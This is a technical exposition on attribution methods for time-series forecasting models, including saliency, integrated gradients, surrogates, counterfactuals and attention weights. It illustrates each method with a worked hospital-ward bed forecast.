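The gradient of the forecast with respect to a past value is the rate at which the forecast changes when that value changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. For the ward it is 2 for Wednesday, −1 for Tuesday and 0 for Monday. Researchers call a chart of such gradients a saliency map. Computing one takes one forward and one backward pass through the network for each target number, however many inputs there are, so all 144 gradients for the hospital window take about as much computation as two or three runs of the forecaster. Many saliency maps plot absolute values, which would hide that a busier Tuesday lowers the forecast.

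A gradient measures the forecast's sensitivity to an input rather than the input's contribution, so the manager cannot tell from Wednesday's gradient of 2 how many of the 38 forecast patients come from Wednesday's count. The gradients are still 2, −1 and 0 when the counts are 20, 22 and 23 and the forecast is only 24. Gradients also depend on units. A gradient for temperature is per degree and one for heart rate is per beat per minute, so ranking channels by raw gradients means little unless the developers have put the channels on a common scale.

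Each gradient also describes a change at only one step. A patient who stays on the ward for all three days adds one to every count, which raises the forecast by the sum of the three gradients, 2 − 1 + 0 = 1.

Multiplying each gradient by its input gives a rough contribution, 2 × 30 = 60 for Wednesday and −1 × 22 = −22 for Tuesday. These add up to the forecast of 38 only because doubling all the ward's counts doubles its forecast, a property most networks lack.

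### Flat regions and long windows

Suppose the developers cap the ward's forecast at its 40 beds, and Wednesday's count is 36 instead of 30. The formula gives 36 + 14 = 50, so the forecaster outputs 40. One patient more or fewer on any day would not change the output, so all three gradients are zero, even though the forecast is at its maximum because of Wednesday's count. This is called saturation, meaning that the forecaster's output is constant around this window.

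Risk scores saturate gradually, so gradients of the predicted probability tend to be smallest for the patients in most danger. Explaining the log-odds instead avoids this saturation, but not any that occurs deeper in the network.

Gradients can also change abruptly. With counts of 20, 22 and 22, one more patient on Wednesday raises the forecast by two, while one fewer lowers it by one. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the window with random noise added, which gives about 1.5 for Wednesday and −0.5 for Tuesday. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. It therefore explains a slightly different model from the one in use. If the software averages the gradients' absolute values instead, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

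Another difficulty with recurrent networks is that an old value's gradient is a product with one factor for each later update. If the network keeps 90% of its running summary each hour, the first value in a 48-hour window goes through 47 updates, so its gradient is about 0.7% of the newest value's. This vanishing gradient has two possible interpretations.

If the gradient for an old value is near zero, the network may have forgotten the value, in which case the gradient is faithful, or it may have stored the value in a form that small changes do not affect. For example, a unit might switch on when a patient's temperature passes 39 °C and stay on for the rest of the window. Changing an early reading from 39.8 to 39.7 leaves the unit on, so the gradient is zero, but removing the fever would keep the unit off and might change the forecast a lot. A saliency map cannot distinguish the two cases,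 but replacing the whole feverish stretch would. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) found no clear difference between saliency rankings and random ones for LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they keep.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a window x′ made of fill values and moves in a straight line to the real window x. Each input's score is the distance it travels times its average gradient on the way:

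$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here α runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the real window. If the capped forecaster starts from zeros and the real Wednesday count is 36, the forecast rises until α = 0.8 and then stays flat. Wednesday's gradient is 2 up to that point and 0 after it, an average of 1.6, so Wednesday scores 1.6 × 36 = 57.6. Tuesday's gradient averages −0.8, so Tuesday scores −0.8 × 22 = −17.6. The scores add up to the forecast of 40, whereas the plain gradients were all zero.

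The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Over each tiny stretch of the line, the forecast changes by the sum of each input's gradient times its small movement. Over the whole line, these changes add up to f(x) − f(x′), and each input's share of them adds up to its score. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes completeness as what gives an attribution's size and sign their meaning. A score of +12 can therefore be read as 12 patients, which a plain gradient does not allow.

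In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over m points on the line:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i\approx(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

Suppose the manager wants to compare this week with last week, when the counts were 20, 30 and 22 and the forecast was 22. On the first half of the line, Wednesday's count is below Tuesday's, so the gradient is 1 for Wednesday and 0 for Tuesday. On the second half, the gradients are 2 and −1, so the averages over the whole line are 1.5 and −0.5. Wednesday gained eight patients and scores 1.5 × 8 = 12. Tuesday lost eight and scores −0.5 × (−8) = 4. The two scores add up to 16, the gap between the two forecasts. If the gradients are averaged over only five points on the line, the scores add up to 17.6, which is 10% too much. With 25 points, they add up to 16.32.

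Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to bring the sum within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the sum and add points if it is off. This check tests only the arithmetic, so giving all 38 patients to Monday would also pass when the start is zero.

### Why the ward's scores differ from its Shapley values

Both integrated gradients and Shapley values distribute the same total, but they can split it differently:

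| Method | Fill value | Tuesday | Wednesday | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0 | −22 | +60 | 38 |
| Shapley values | 0 | −11 | +49 | 38 |
| Integrated gradients | 24 | +2 | +12 | 14 |
| Shapley values | 24 | +2 | +12 | 14 |

Monday scores 0 in every row. With a fill value of 0, integrated gradients raises all three counts from 0 in proportion, so halfway along the path they are 10, 11 and 15. Wednesday's count stays above Tuesday's along the whole path, so the gradients stay at 2 for Wednesday and −1 for Tuesday. The scores are 2 × 30 = 60 for Wednesday and −1 × 22 = −22 for Tuesday.

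Shapley values average over the orders in which the days' counts can be restored, and Tuesday's effect depends on that order. If Tuesday is restored first, Wednesday is still at zero, so there is no rise and Tuesday's 22 patients have no effect. The two methods differ because Shapley values include windows in which the count falls from Tuesday to Wednesday, while the straight line from zero includes no such windows.

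With a fill value of 24, neither method meets a falling count, so they agree.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can split credit differently, and the mathematics does not determine which split is better. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always gives equal scores to two interchangeable inputs with equal values. Shapley values also meet this condition, but by averaging over several paths. In the researchers' example, a function returns the smaller of two inputs, which start at zero and end at 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that ends at 1, while Shapley values give each input half. The researchers call the preference between the methods "somewhat subjective". *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) traces both methods to the economics of cost sharing, where researchers have long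 had several ways of extending Shapley's idea to continuous quantities.

One practical advantage of integrated gradients for a forecaster is that it never produces the window 20, 0, 30. But half-size versions of a window can also be unrealistic, and the choice of start matters as much as the choice of any fill value. The start is also easy to misreport. If developers standardise the counts before training, so that 0 stands for the average of 24, an "all-zero baseline" in their code gives attributions of +12 and +2. In raw counts, an all-zero baseline means an empty ward and gives +60 and −22.

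Some forecasters, such as Chronos-2, normalise each series by its own history. If such a model also scales its output back, halving every value in the raw window halves the forecast and leaves the gradients unchanged. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline then equals gradient times input. The extra points along the straight line from zero to the input add no information, so they don't remove any saturation that affects the gradient at the input.

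### Temporal saliency rescaling

Gradient maps of windows with several channels have another weakness. Ismail and colleagues found that the maps often located the right time steps but marked nearly every channel at those steps, whether it carried information or not. Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time steps and channels separately. It works on top of any method that produces a map, and runs as follows:

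1. Compute the map for the real window.
2. For each time step, set all channels at that step to zero and compute the map again. The step's score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two maps.
3. For each step whose score is above a chosen threshold, set one channel at a time to zero, compute the map again and score the channel in the same way. At steps below the threshold, every channel scores zero.
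4. Multiply the step's score by the channel's score to get the final number for that cell.

Suppose an hour scores 8, and within that hour heart rate scores 5 and temperature 0.5. Multiplying gives final scores of 40 and 4, even if both cells had the same colour in the original map.

The third step of the published pseudocode is ambiguous. Its comment describes masking one channel at one time step, but its formula sets the channel to zero across the whole window. Under the formula, a channel has the same score at every hour that passes the threshold, so the final map cannot show that a forecast depends on heart rate at midnight and on temperature at noon.

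This procedure scores each step by how much the map changes, so a step that strongly affects the forecast can still score zero. In the ward example, with plain gradients as the underlying map, setting Wednesday to zero changes the gradients from 2 and −1 to 1 and 0, so Wednesday scores 2. Setting Tuesday to zero leaves the gradients at 2 and −1, so Tuesday scores 0, although the forecast jumps from 38 to 60. If the forecaster is linear throughout, the gradients never change and every step scores zero. The scores depend heavily on the choice of underlying map. With gradient times input, Tuesday scores 22 and Wednesday 82.

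On one of their synthetic datasets, rescaling raised the plain gradient's combined precision and recall in finding the informative cells from 0.33 to 0.40, where 1 is perfect. It did not help SmoothGrad. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. The hospital window needs one original map, 48 for the time steps and up to 144 for the channels. If each is an integrated-gradients map with 50 points, one forecast needs up to 9,650 gradient computations. The threshold is meant to reduce this number, but it also sets every cell to zero in a time step that falls just below the threshold.

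### TIMING

In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) keep integrated gradients but change its path. They object that the straight line from zero scales all values down together, which preserves the pattern over time, so the method never tests the effect of breaking that pattern. They also object that the scaled-down windows may be out of distribution. The first objection applies exactly to the ward, where no window on the straight line had a falling count.

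TIMING holds some stretches of the window at their real values while the rest grow from zero. A mask M marks each cell, that is, each channel d at each time t, with 1 if it grows and 0 if it stays fixed. For one mask, the score is

$$\mathrm{MaskingIG}_{t,d}(x,M)=x_{t,d}\,M_{t,d}\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(\alpha(M\odot x)+(1-M)\odot x\bigr)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha$$

where ⊙ multiplies cell by cell. The final score averages over random masks, counting only those in which the cell itself grows:

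$$\mathrm{TIMING}_{t,d}(x)=\mathbb{E}_M\bigl[\mathrm{MaskingIG}_{t,d}(x,M)\,\big|\,M_{t,d}=1\bigr]$$

The fixed cells come in segments, runs of neighbouring steps in one channel, because single fixed points would not preserve any pattern. A full integration for every mask would be slow, but Jang and colleagues prove that averaging over masks and integrating can be done in either order, so the software can draw a new mask at each point of a single path. At each point it scales the window, restores the real values in the chosen segments, computes the gradients and discards those of the restored cells. At the end it averages each cell's remaining gradients and multiplies the result by the cell's value. This took about 0.04 seconds per window on intensive-care records.

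In the ward example, suppose that while one day's count grows, the other's is held fixed half the time. If Tuesday's count grows too, Wednesday scores 60, as before. If Tuesday's is fixed at 22, Wednesday's starts below it, so the rise is switched off for most of the way and Wednesday scores 38. Wednesday's average score is 49. Tuesday scores −22 in both cases, because Wednesday's count is always above Tuesday's. TIMING's scores therefore reflect Wednesday's dependence on Tuesday, which those of plain integrated gradients did not.

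But 49 − 22 = 27, while the forecast is 38. TIMING does not satisfy completeness, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. It keeps two other properties of integrated gradients: an input that alone accounts for a difference between two windows gets a non-zero score, and two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. Losing completeness may not matter much for a classifier whose users want only a ranking. For a forecast in patients or megawatts it is a real drawback, because nobody can present the scores as shares of the forecast, and developers can't check their arithmetic by summing the scores.

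The benefit varied between datasets. Jang and colleagues used a measure they introduced in the same paper. For predictions of death in intensive care, plain integrated gradients scored 0.342, fixing random single points raised the score to at most 0.354, and fixing segments raised it to 0.366, with standard errors of about 0.02. On boiler faults, TIMING more than doubled the score of integrated gradients. All the tests used classifiers, so the gains may not carry over to forecasts of quantities. I also doubt that TIMING fully meets the second objection. When a stretch fixed at its real values sits next to one near zero, the window contains a sudden drop, such as 22 patients on the ward on Tuesday and almost none on Wednesday.

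### Following the network's own updates

Another group of methods traces the forecast backwards through the network's arithmetic. For recurrent networks, Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, propose REAT. It rests on the observation that many recurrent networks update their summary h in the same form:

$$h_t=a_t\odot h_{t-1}+\tilde h_t$$

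The network keeps a fraction a of the old summary and adds new evidence h̃. What step t contributes to the final summary is the evidence it added, times all the later fractions. Applying the output layer's weights W to that gives the step's score:

$$S_t=W\Bigl[(h_t-a_t\odot h_{t-1})\odot\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}a_k\Bigr]$$

For example, a network might keep a single number as its summary, halve it each day before adding the new input, and have an output weight of 1. If it adds 4 on Monday, 2 on Tuesday and 6 on Wednesday, the final summary is 1 + 1 + 6 = 8, and the days score 1, 1 and 6. Crediting each day with the change in the summary would give 4, 0 and 4, which overstates Monday because it ignores the later halving.

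REAT needs one forward pass, and adding the scores of neighbouring steps gives a score for the whole stretch, such as a night shift. The update rule holds exactly for the GRU, a common gated network, and approximately for the LSTM. Du and colleagues tested REAT on classifying the sentiment of short texts. Deleting the sentence it ranked highest lowered a GRU's probability for its original answer by 0.311 on average, compared with 0.255 for integrated gradients and 0.301 for gradient times input.

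The decomposition assigns credit for evidence to the step at which it arrives, even when that evidence depends on earlier steps. A recurrent network that computes the ward's rise would do so on Wednesday, by comparing the new count with its memory of Tuesday, and REAT would credit the result to Wednesday. REAT also treats the fractions a as fixed, although in a GRU they depend on the inputs, so a reading that made the network discard everything before it would get no credit for that effect.

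Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output in any layered network. Each unit divides its share of the forecast among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to the unit's value. In the ward example, the forecast of 38 splits into 30 for Wednesday's level and 8 for the rise. The rise is 30 − 22, so its 8 splits into +30 for Wednesday and −22 for Tuesday. The totals are therefore +60 for Wednesday and −22 for Tuesday. The proportions become unstable when a unit's inputs nearly cancel, so a common variant adds a small constant to the denominator.

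Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that produce the same output for every input, and they construct such a pair. As with the two versions of the ward formula, whether this is a defect depends on whether the explanation is meant to cover intermediate steps. But LRP is only a rule for dividing numbers, so a difference between two sets of scores may come from the rule itself.

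## Simple imitation models and altered histories

Some forecasting models run on a supplier's server and return only forecasts, so outside users cannot compute their gradients. An analyst can still alter the input window, collect the new forecasts and fit a simple model that imitates them. If this surrogate is accurate near the real window, its coefficients describe how the forecasting model behaves there. The analyst can also search directly for an altered window that would have produced a different forecast.

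### Fitting a line around one window

The best-known local surrogate method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. As *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) describes it, LIME generates altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, weights each copy by its closeness to the original and fits a simple model, usually a linear regression. For a forecaster, the regression minimises

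$$\sum_i w_i\,\bigl[f(x_i)-\beta_0-\beta^{\top}x_i\bigr]^2$$

where x_i is an altered window, f(x_i) is its forecast, and the weight w_i shrinks as x_i gets further from the real window. The coefficients β are the explanation. KernelSHAP fits such a model too, but its inputs record only whether each value is present.

"Close" is hard to define for a time series. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025), a review, asks whether it means neighbouring points in time or points with a similar past. It also warns that adding random noise to each value breaks the dependence between neighbouring steps, and that explanations for two successive steps may differ drastically even if the model is stable. One remedy is to alter whole segments, as the variant TS-MULE does. Kreuzer and colleagues instead shift one value and its neighbours together, by an amount that tapers off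 on either side, so a higher temperature at noon comes with slightly higher temperatures at eleven and one.

### TSFeatLIME

Ma, McAreavey and Liu (2024), in *TSFeatLIME*, create altered windows by rearranging parts of the real one. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Subtract a moving average from the window, which leaves the short-term deviations.
2. Cut the deviations into overlapping blocks of neighbouring steps. A 12-month window has eight blocks of five months.
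3. Swap randomly chosen blocks and add the moving average back. Repeat this to get 1,000 altered windows.
4. Run the forecaster on each altered window and measure the window's distance from the real one.
5. Compute a few features of each altered window and fit a linear regression from the features to the forecasts, with more weight on closer windows.

The moving block bootstrap moves whole blocks of values, which preserves the order within each block. The simple model's features can be lags, which are single past values, or averages of several past values. For the ward's Thursday forecast, the first lag is Wednesday's value of 30, and the rolling mean of the last two days is 26. Staff may find one coefficient for "the average of the last two days" easier to follow than a dozen coefficients for single days.

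Ma and colleagues tested the surrogate on LSTM forecasts of monthly furniture sales and Spanish electricity demand. With lag features, weighting by distance cut the average gap between surrogate and forecaster from 8.13% to 2.41% on sales, and from 1.77% to 0.91% on electricity. Replacing the lags with expanding means, which average over ever longer stretches, more than doubled the weighted surrogate's error on electricity, to 2.08%, although they conclude that the choice of features makes little difference to accuracy. They also showed the explanations to 80 of the 160 participants in a user study.

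The published pseudocode passes the distances to the regression without a formula for converting them to weights. If the distances were used directly as weights, the regression would favour the windows furthest from the real one, so anyone who reimplements the method should check the weights.

The surrogate's accuracy also depends on how much the procedure alters the windows. On the sales data, swapping four blocks instead of two raised the error from 2.41% to 8.64%. A low error may therefore mean only that the altered windows were nearly the same as the real one. Every altered window keeps the real window's moving average, so the surrogate learns little about how the forecast would change if the ward had been fuller all week.

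### Where a straight line fails

For the ward, the surrogate 2 × Wednesday − Tuesday matches the forecaster exactly as long as Wednesday's count is at least as high as Tuesday's. If the count is 22 on Tuesday and 20 on Wednesday, the surrogate predicts 18, while the forecaster predicts 20 because there is no rise to add. A manager who used the surrogate's coefficients to estimate the forecast after a quiet Wednesday would guess too low.

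Widening the neighbourhood doesn't solve this. Suppose the altered windows keep Tuesday at 22 and set Wednesday to 14, 22 and 30, with equal weights. The forecasts are 14, 22 and 38, and the best-fitting line has a slope of 1.5. The forecaster's slope is 1 when the count falls and 2 when it rises, so the line is too steep for falls and too shallow for rises. The line also gives 36.7 for the real window, while the forecaster gives 38.

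A standard check would miss the problem. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) measures a surrogate's accuracy by its local R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. R² is 0.96 for the three ward windows. The paper also repeats each explanation with ten random seeds and treats agreement between runs as a sign that the linear approximation works well. But agreement shows only that sampling noise is low, because large samples that mix rising and falling counts would give much the same compromise slope every time.

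*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) recommends surrogates flexible enough to approximate a non-linear model. A surrogate with separate rules for rising and falling counts would match the ward forecasts exactly, but for a large network it might need too many rules for anyone to read.

*NVExplain* has preliminary results that suggest the loss can be large in practice. Its main method scores past steps by how much the forecaster's internal representation changes as the window moves forward. An optional second stage fits a sparse linear surrogate for each channel and future step. To test faithfulness, the researchers replaced the highest-ranked past steps with average values and counted the future steps at which the forecast moved enough, and by clearly more than after control replacements. Adding the surrogate stage lowered the pass rate on all four datasets:

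| Dataset | Without surrogate | With surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (industrial monitoring) | 99.1% | 96.8% |
| Exchange rates | 88.9% | 59.9% |
| Influenza-like illness | 67.1% | 50.6% |
| Weather | 96.3% | 72.1% |

The researchers attribute the drop to non-linear dynamics and advise using the surrogate only where checks of local linearity give acceptable results. The comparison needs replication, partly because the formula for the main method is puzzling. As printed, it sums changes from the newest step back to each lag, so an older step can never score lower than a more recent one, but the paper describes a weather map that concentrates on recent steps.

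### Imitating a whole ensemble

A surrogate can also imitate a forecaster across many windows. Zhao and Ma (2025), in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, did this for AutoGluon-TimeSeries, software that combines statistical models, neural networks and pretrained forecasters. They found that one direct method, shuffling a feature's values and measuring the effect, gave unstable results on the ensemble, so they trained LightGBM, a model built from many decision trees, to reproduce the ensemble's forecasts. They then computed Shapley values for LightGBM. They used daily Walmart sales for 70 combinations of store and department, forecast 28 days ahead.

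Zhao and Ma first standardise each series by its own mean and spread to put them all on a common scale. Three of their example items sell about 1,180, 117 and 12 units a week, an average of 436. Without this step, if an explanation of the smallest item started from that average, its contributions would have to add up to about −424, and nearly all of that total would reflect the item's size.

To test faithfulness, Zhao and Ma added an artificial price effect to the data. In their illustration, raising a price from $10 to $11 lowers demand from 102 to 92. They retrained the surrogate on the altered data, and its Shapley values for price had a correlation of 0.961 with the known effects. They acknowledge that the test mainly covers one feature's separate effect and may miss interactions. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so it would be just as high if every Shapley value were doubled.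 More fundamentally, the surrogate learned the effect from data to which the researchers had added it. The result shows that LightGBM and its Shapley values can recover such an effect, but not that they recover how AutoGluon reached its forecasts.

The surrogate imitated AutoGluon better on series with regular patterns. Zhao and Ma measured regularity by spectral predictability, which is high when a few cycles, such as a weekly one, account for most of a series' variation. They compared each series' score with that of pure noise of the same length. Both the forecasts and the surrogate's imitation of them were much worse for series that scored near or below noise. Of the 70 store-and-department series, 66 scored above noise, but only 496 of the 3,049 individual product series did. The experiments used the store-and-department series, so the surrogate would probably do worse on individual products.

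When the surrogate and AutoGluon disagree, Zhao and Ma offer an optional fix that rescales the contributions to match AutoGluon's forecast. They say it has no theoretical support, and it can make an explanation worse. For the ward with Wednesday at 20 and a fill value of 0, the linear surrogate assigns +40 to Wednesday and −22 to Tuesday, for a total of 18. Rescaling to 20 gives +44.4 and −24.4. The forecaster's own Shapley values are +30 and −10, so the rescaled contributions have the right sum but are further from those values. The rescaled chart also hides the two-patient gap that would have warned a reader about the surrogate.

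### Searching for an altered history

A counterfactual is an altered window that would have produced a different forecast. For example, if Wednesday's count had been 28, the ward's forecast would have been 28 + 6 = 34. Anyone with access to the forecaster can check this exactly by running it once on the altered window, which is an advantage over a surrogate's coefficients.

Schlegel and Seidl (2026), in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, survey such methods for classifiers. The usual search minimises a sum of two terms:

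$$x^{\mathrm{cf}}=\arg\min_{x'}\ \mathrm{loss}\bigl(f(x'),y^*\bigr)+\lambda\,d(x',x)$$

The first term measures how far the new forecast is from the desired one, y\*, and the second measures how far the altered window x′ is from the real one. Researchers often add a sparsity penalty, so that few values change, and plausibility constraints, so that the altered window could have occurred.

The closest window depends on the distance measure. To reach 34 with the smallest total of absolute changes, the search lowers Wednesday to 28 and leaves Tuesday unchanged. Euclidean distance squares the changes before adding them, so spreading the change across both days gives a smaller distance, and the closest window has 28.4 patients on Wednesday and 22.8 on Tuesday.

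*Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Miliou and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to forecasts of several steps with a method called ForecastCF. The user sets a lower and an upper bound for each future step. The search starts at the real window and follows the gradient until every step of the forecast lies within its bounds or the iterations run out. The loss has no term for distance, so the altered window stays close only because the search starts at the real one and stops early. The search adapts its step size separately for each past value. On the ward, with an upper bound of 34, this would move Tuesday and Wednesday by equal amounts, to about 23.3 and 28.7, although Wednesday has twice the effect. With the 40-bed cap and a Wednesday count of 36, the gradients are all zero, so the search could not start.

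Wang and colleagues' data included hospital records, for which the forecaster used 24 hours of blood pressure to predict the next eight hours. For a recurrent forecaster, ForecastCF brought 94% of the forecast steps within bounds while leaving 85% of the past values almost unchanged. Multiplying the whole input window by a constant brought only 55% of the steps within bounds.

Later results were much less favourable. In *ConTex*, Voets, Tercan and colleagues (2026) compared ForecastCF with a simple shift of the whole window on 16 combinations of dataset and forecaster. ForecastCF brought a smaller share of forecast steps within bounds than the shift did in all 16. On daily cash withdrawals, which both studies used, ForecastCF's share was at least 99% in Wang and colleagues' study and between 32% and 62% in *ConTex*. The studies used different forecasters, but their different target bounds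 probably explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues derived the bounds from each window's own values, which makes them easier to reach, while Voets and colleagues set them without regard to the window.

Voets and colleagues' own method, ConTex, trains a network once to propose which past steps to change and by how much. It then takes about 0.007 seconds per window, compared with 32 to 108 seconds for ForecastCF in their runtime test. With one forecaster on the cash data, ConTex brought 97% of steps within bounds, against 52% for ForecastCF, but its altered windows were nearly four times as far from the real ones as ForecastCF's. That shorter distance is not an advantage for ForecastCF, because small changes that miss the target are not useful counterfactuals.

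### Keeping the altered window realistic

Neither ForecastCF nor ConTex explicitly rules out impossible windows, and sparsity can make them more likely. If a patient has had a fever of 39 °C all night, changing only the 3 a.m. reading to 37 °C is a sparse change, but fevers do not vanish for an hour and then return, so the window is out of distribution. In *GenFacts*, Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) generate counterfactuals for classifiers, have people rate them, and argue that plausibility matters more than sparsity alone.

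*Navigating Time's Possibilities* (Zuin and Veloso, 2026) builds plausibility into the search. Its models predict a range of likely next values for each input variable, from low to high quantiles. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best candidates, then picks a quantile for each variable at each step, favouring paths that are likely, similar to the original and close to the desired forecast. The method searches for future paths of the inputs and leaves the recorded past unchanged. Zuin and Veloso applied it to a food factory's vacuum system with 33 variables.

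*Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (Kinjo, 2025) describes a method that lets the user restrict the changes to variables that someone controls. For a sales forecast, the search may change advertising but not the weather. The method can also penalize changes more heavily if they are harder to make.

### Two correct answers

The ward's forecast would also have fallen to 34 if Tuesday's count had been 26, because the rise would then have been four instead of eight. Two fewer patients on Wednesday or four more on Tuesday would each have produced this change, so both explanations are correct. Zuin and Veloso call this the Rashomon effect, and Kinjo notes that it is generally hard to guarantee a single best counterfactual for a complex model.

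The two answers are compatible because each describes the forecaster's behaviour on a different window. Together they show that the forecaster uses both days and responds twice as strongly to Wednesday as to Tuesday. A manager who saw only the first answer would have no reason to suspect that Tuesday mattered. Software that shows only one counterfactual should therefore display the rule used to select it, which is usually based on distance. Here that rule favours Wednesday, because its count has to change by only two.

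Failed counterfactuals are also informative. No change to Tuesday's count alone can bring the forecast below 30, because a higher count can only remove the rise. Lowering Wednesday's count to 25 brings the forecast to 28.

Even a complete list of counterfactuals would not show how the forecaster reached 38. The two versions of the ward formula, one with a separate step for the rise and one without, have the same counterfactuals.

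### Why a changed input is not advice

Suppose the manager reads that a Tuesday count of 26 would have lowered the forecast, and admits four extra patients the following Tuesday. Those patients will probably still be there on Wednesday. If they are, the counts will be 26 on Tuesday and 34 on Wednesday, and the forecast will be 34 + 8 = 42, four higher than before. The counterfactual was correct, but it held Wednesday's count fixed, which the manager cannot do.

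Wang and colleagues call their counterfactuals actionable. In their example, a shop wants its sales forecast to rise, and ForecastCF alters the past 14 days of sales. They suggest that a marketing campaign could bring about the higher values in days 9 to 14, but those days are over by the time anyone makes the forecast. The altered history could at most suggest a sales pattern to aim for in the next fortnight, and only if a campaign could produce that pattern.

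Restricting the changes to controllable variables, as Kinjo does, removes the impossible suggestions, but the result still only describes what would change the forecast. If a shop has always advertised just before Christmas, a forecasting model may predict high sales whenever advertising is high, whether or not the advertising causes them. Zuin and Veloso choose related variables with a Granger test, which checks whether one series' past improves predictions of another. They describe the relationships it finds as causal, but one series can help predict another because both respond to something else.

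Schlegel and Seidl note that people use counterfactuals both as explanations and as recommendations, and that recommendations must also be plausible and feasible for the person concerned. Recommendations also need evidence about causes. One extra run of the forecaster can check the explanation "If the recorded count had been 28, the model would have forecast 34", but the recommendation "Discharge two patients and you will need four fewer beds" requires evidence about how discharges affect the ward's need for beds.

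## Explanations built into the forecaster: attention, decomposition and hard masks

Most of the methods so far are post-hoc. Built-in explanations are numbers that the forecaster itself uses to make its forecast, but people can still misread them.

### Why an attention weight is not a contribution

Attention combines several values into one. The network gives each position a weight, with all the weights positive and adding up to 1, and then takes the weighted sum:

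$$z=\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

If three days have attention weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 and values of 0, 10 and 20, the output is 0 + 2 + 6 = 8. The first day has the largest weight but contributes nothing, while the third day contributes 6. A heatmap of the attention weights would make the first day darkest because it leaves out the values.

Attention weights are also never negative, so they cannot show that a busier Tuesday lowers the forecast in the ward example. A weighted average of 20, 22 and 30 cannot exceed 30, so a network that forecasts 38 must do part of the calculation outside that average, either when it computes the values or in later layers.

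Attention weights can also be hard to trace to particular inputs. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that the input to an attention module may not be the input to the model. If a recurrent layer comes first, the value at Wednesday's position contains information from Monday and Tuesday, so a large weight there could reflect any of the three days.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

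In 2019, researchers used recurrent language models to debate whether attention weights explain predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, based their argument on two conditions that would have to hold if the weights did.

Jain and Wallace's first premise was that attention weights should agree with other measures of importance. They compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks for recurrent models, and from 0.48 to 0.84 for a simpler network that processes each word separately. This suggests that the weights lose much of their meaning when an earlier layer mixes the inputs. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and word removal are also imperfect measures,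 but these two agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

The second premise was that different weights should lead to different predictions. In one negative film review, the model's largest weight was on the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave practically the same output. They argued that if both sets of weights fit the prediction, neither can be the reason for it. In the three-day example, weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 0 also produce 8.

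Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A model learns its attention and its other layers together, but Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights separately for each text and had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may offer one explanation without being the only possible one.

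They proposed four tests:

- **Equal weights.** They trained models whose attention weights were all equal. On one news dataset, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention can't explain much in a model that hardly needs it. On hospital notes about diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Different random seeds.** They retrained the same model from different starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. The weights were stable on short film reviews, but varied a lot for patients without diabetes.
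- **Transfer to a simpler model.** They fixed the learned weights inside a network that reads each word in isolation. On the diabetes notes, it scored 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal weights.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention. Such models existed, but their weights differed less from the originals than the hand-made ones did.

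In the transfer test, the adversary's weights scored only 0.503 on the diabetes notes, which supports the view that the original weights contain real information about the words. On the anaemia notes, however, the adversary's weights scored 0.932 and the originals 0.931, so the test did not distinguish them. Useful weights may also be unfaithful, because a weight can point to an informative word even if the original model used that word differently.

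Later work narrowed the dispute without resolving it. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful input scores should prefer attention to saliency methods, which were designed for that purpose. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) urges extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention patterns, and *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) says the debate is unlikely to end soon. In forecasting, *PatchDecomp* (Tomioka and Yoshimura, 2026) still calls the usefulness of attention weights controversial.

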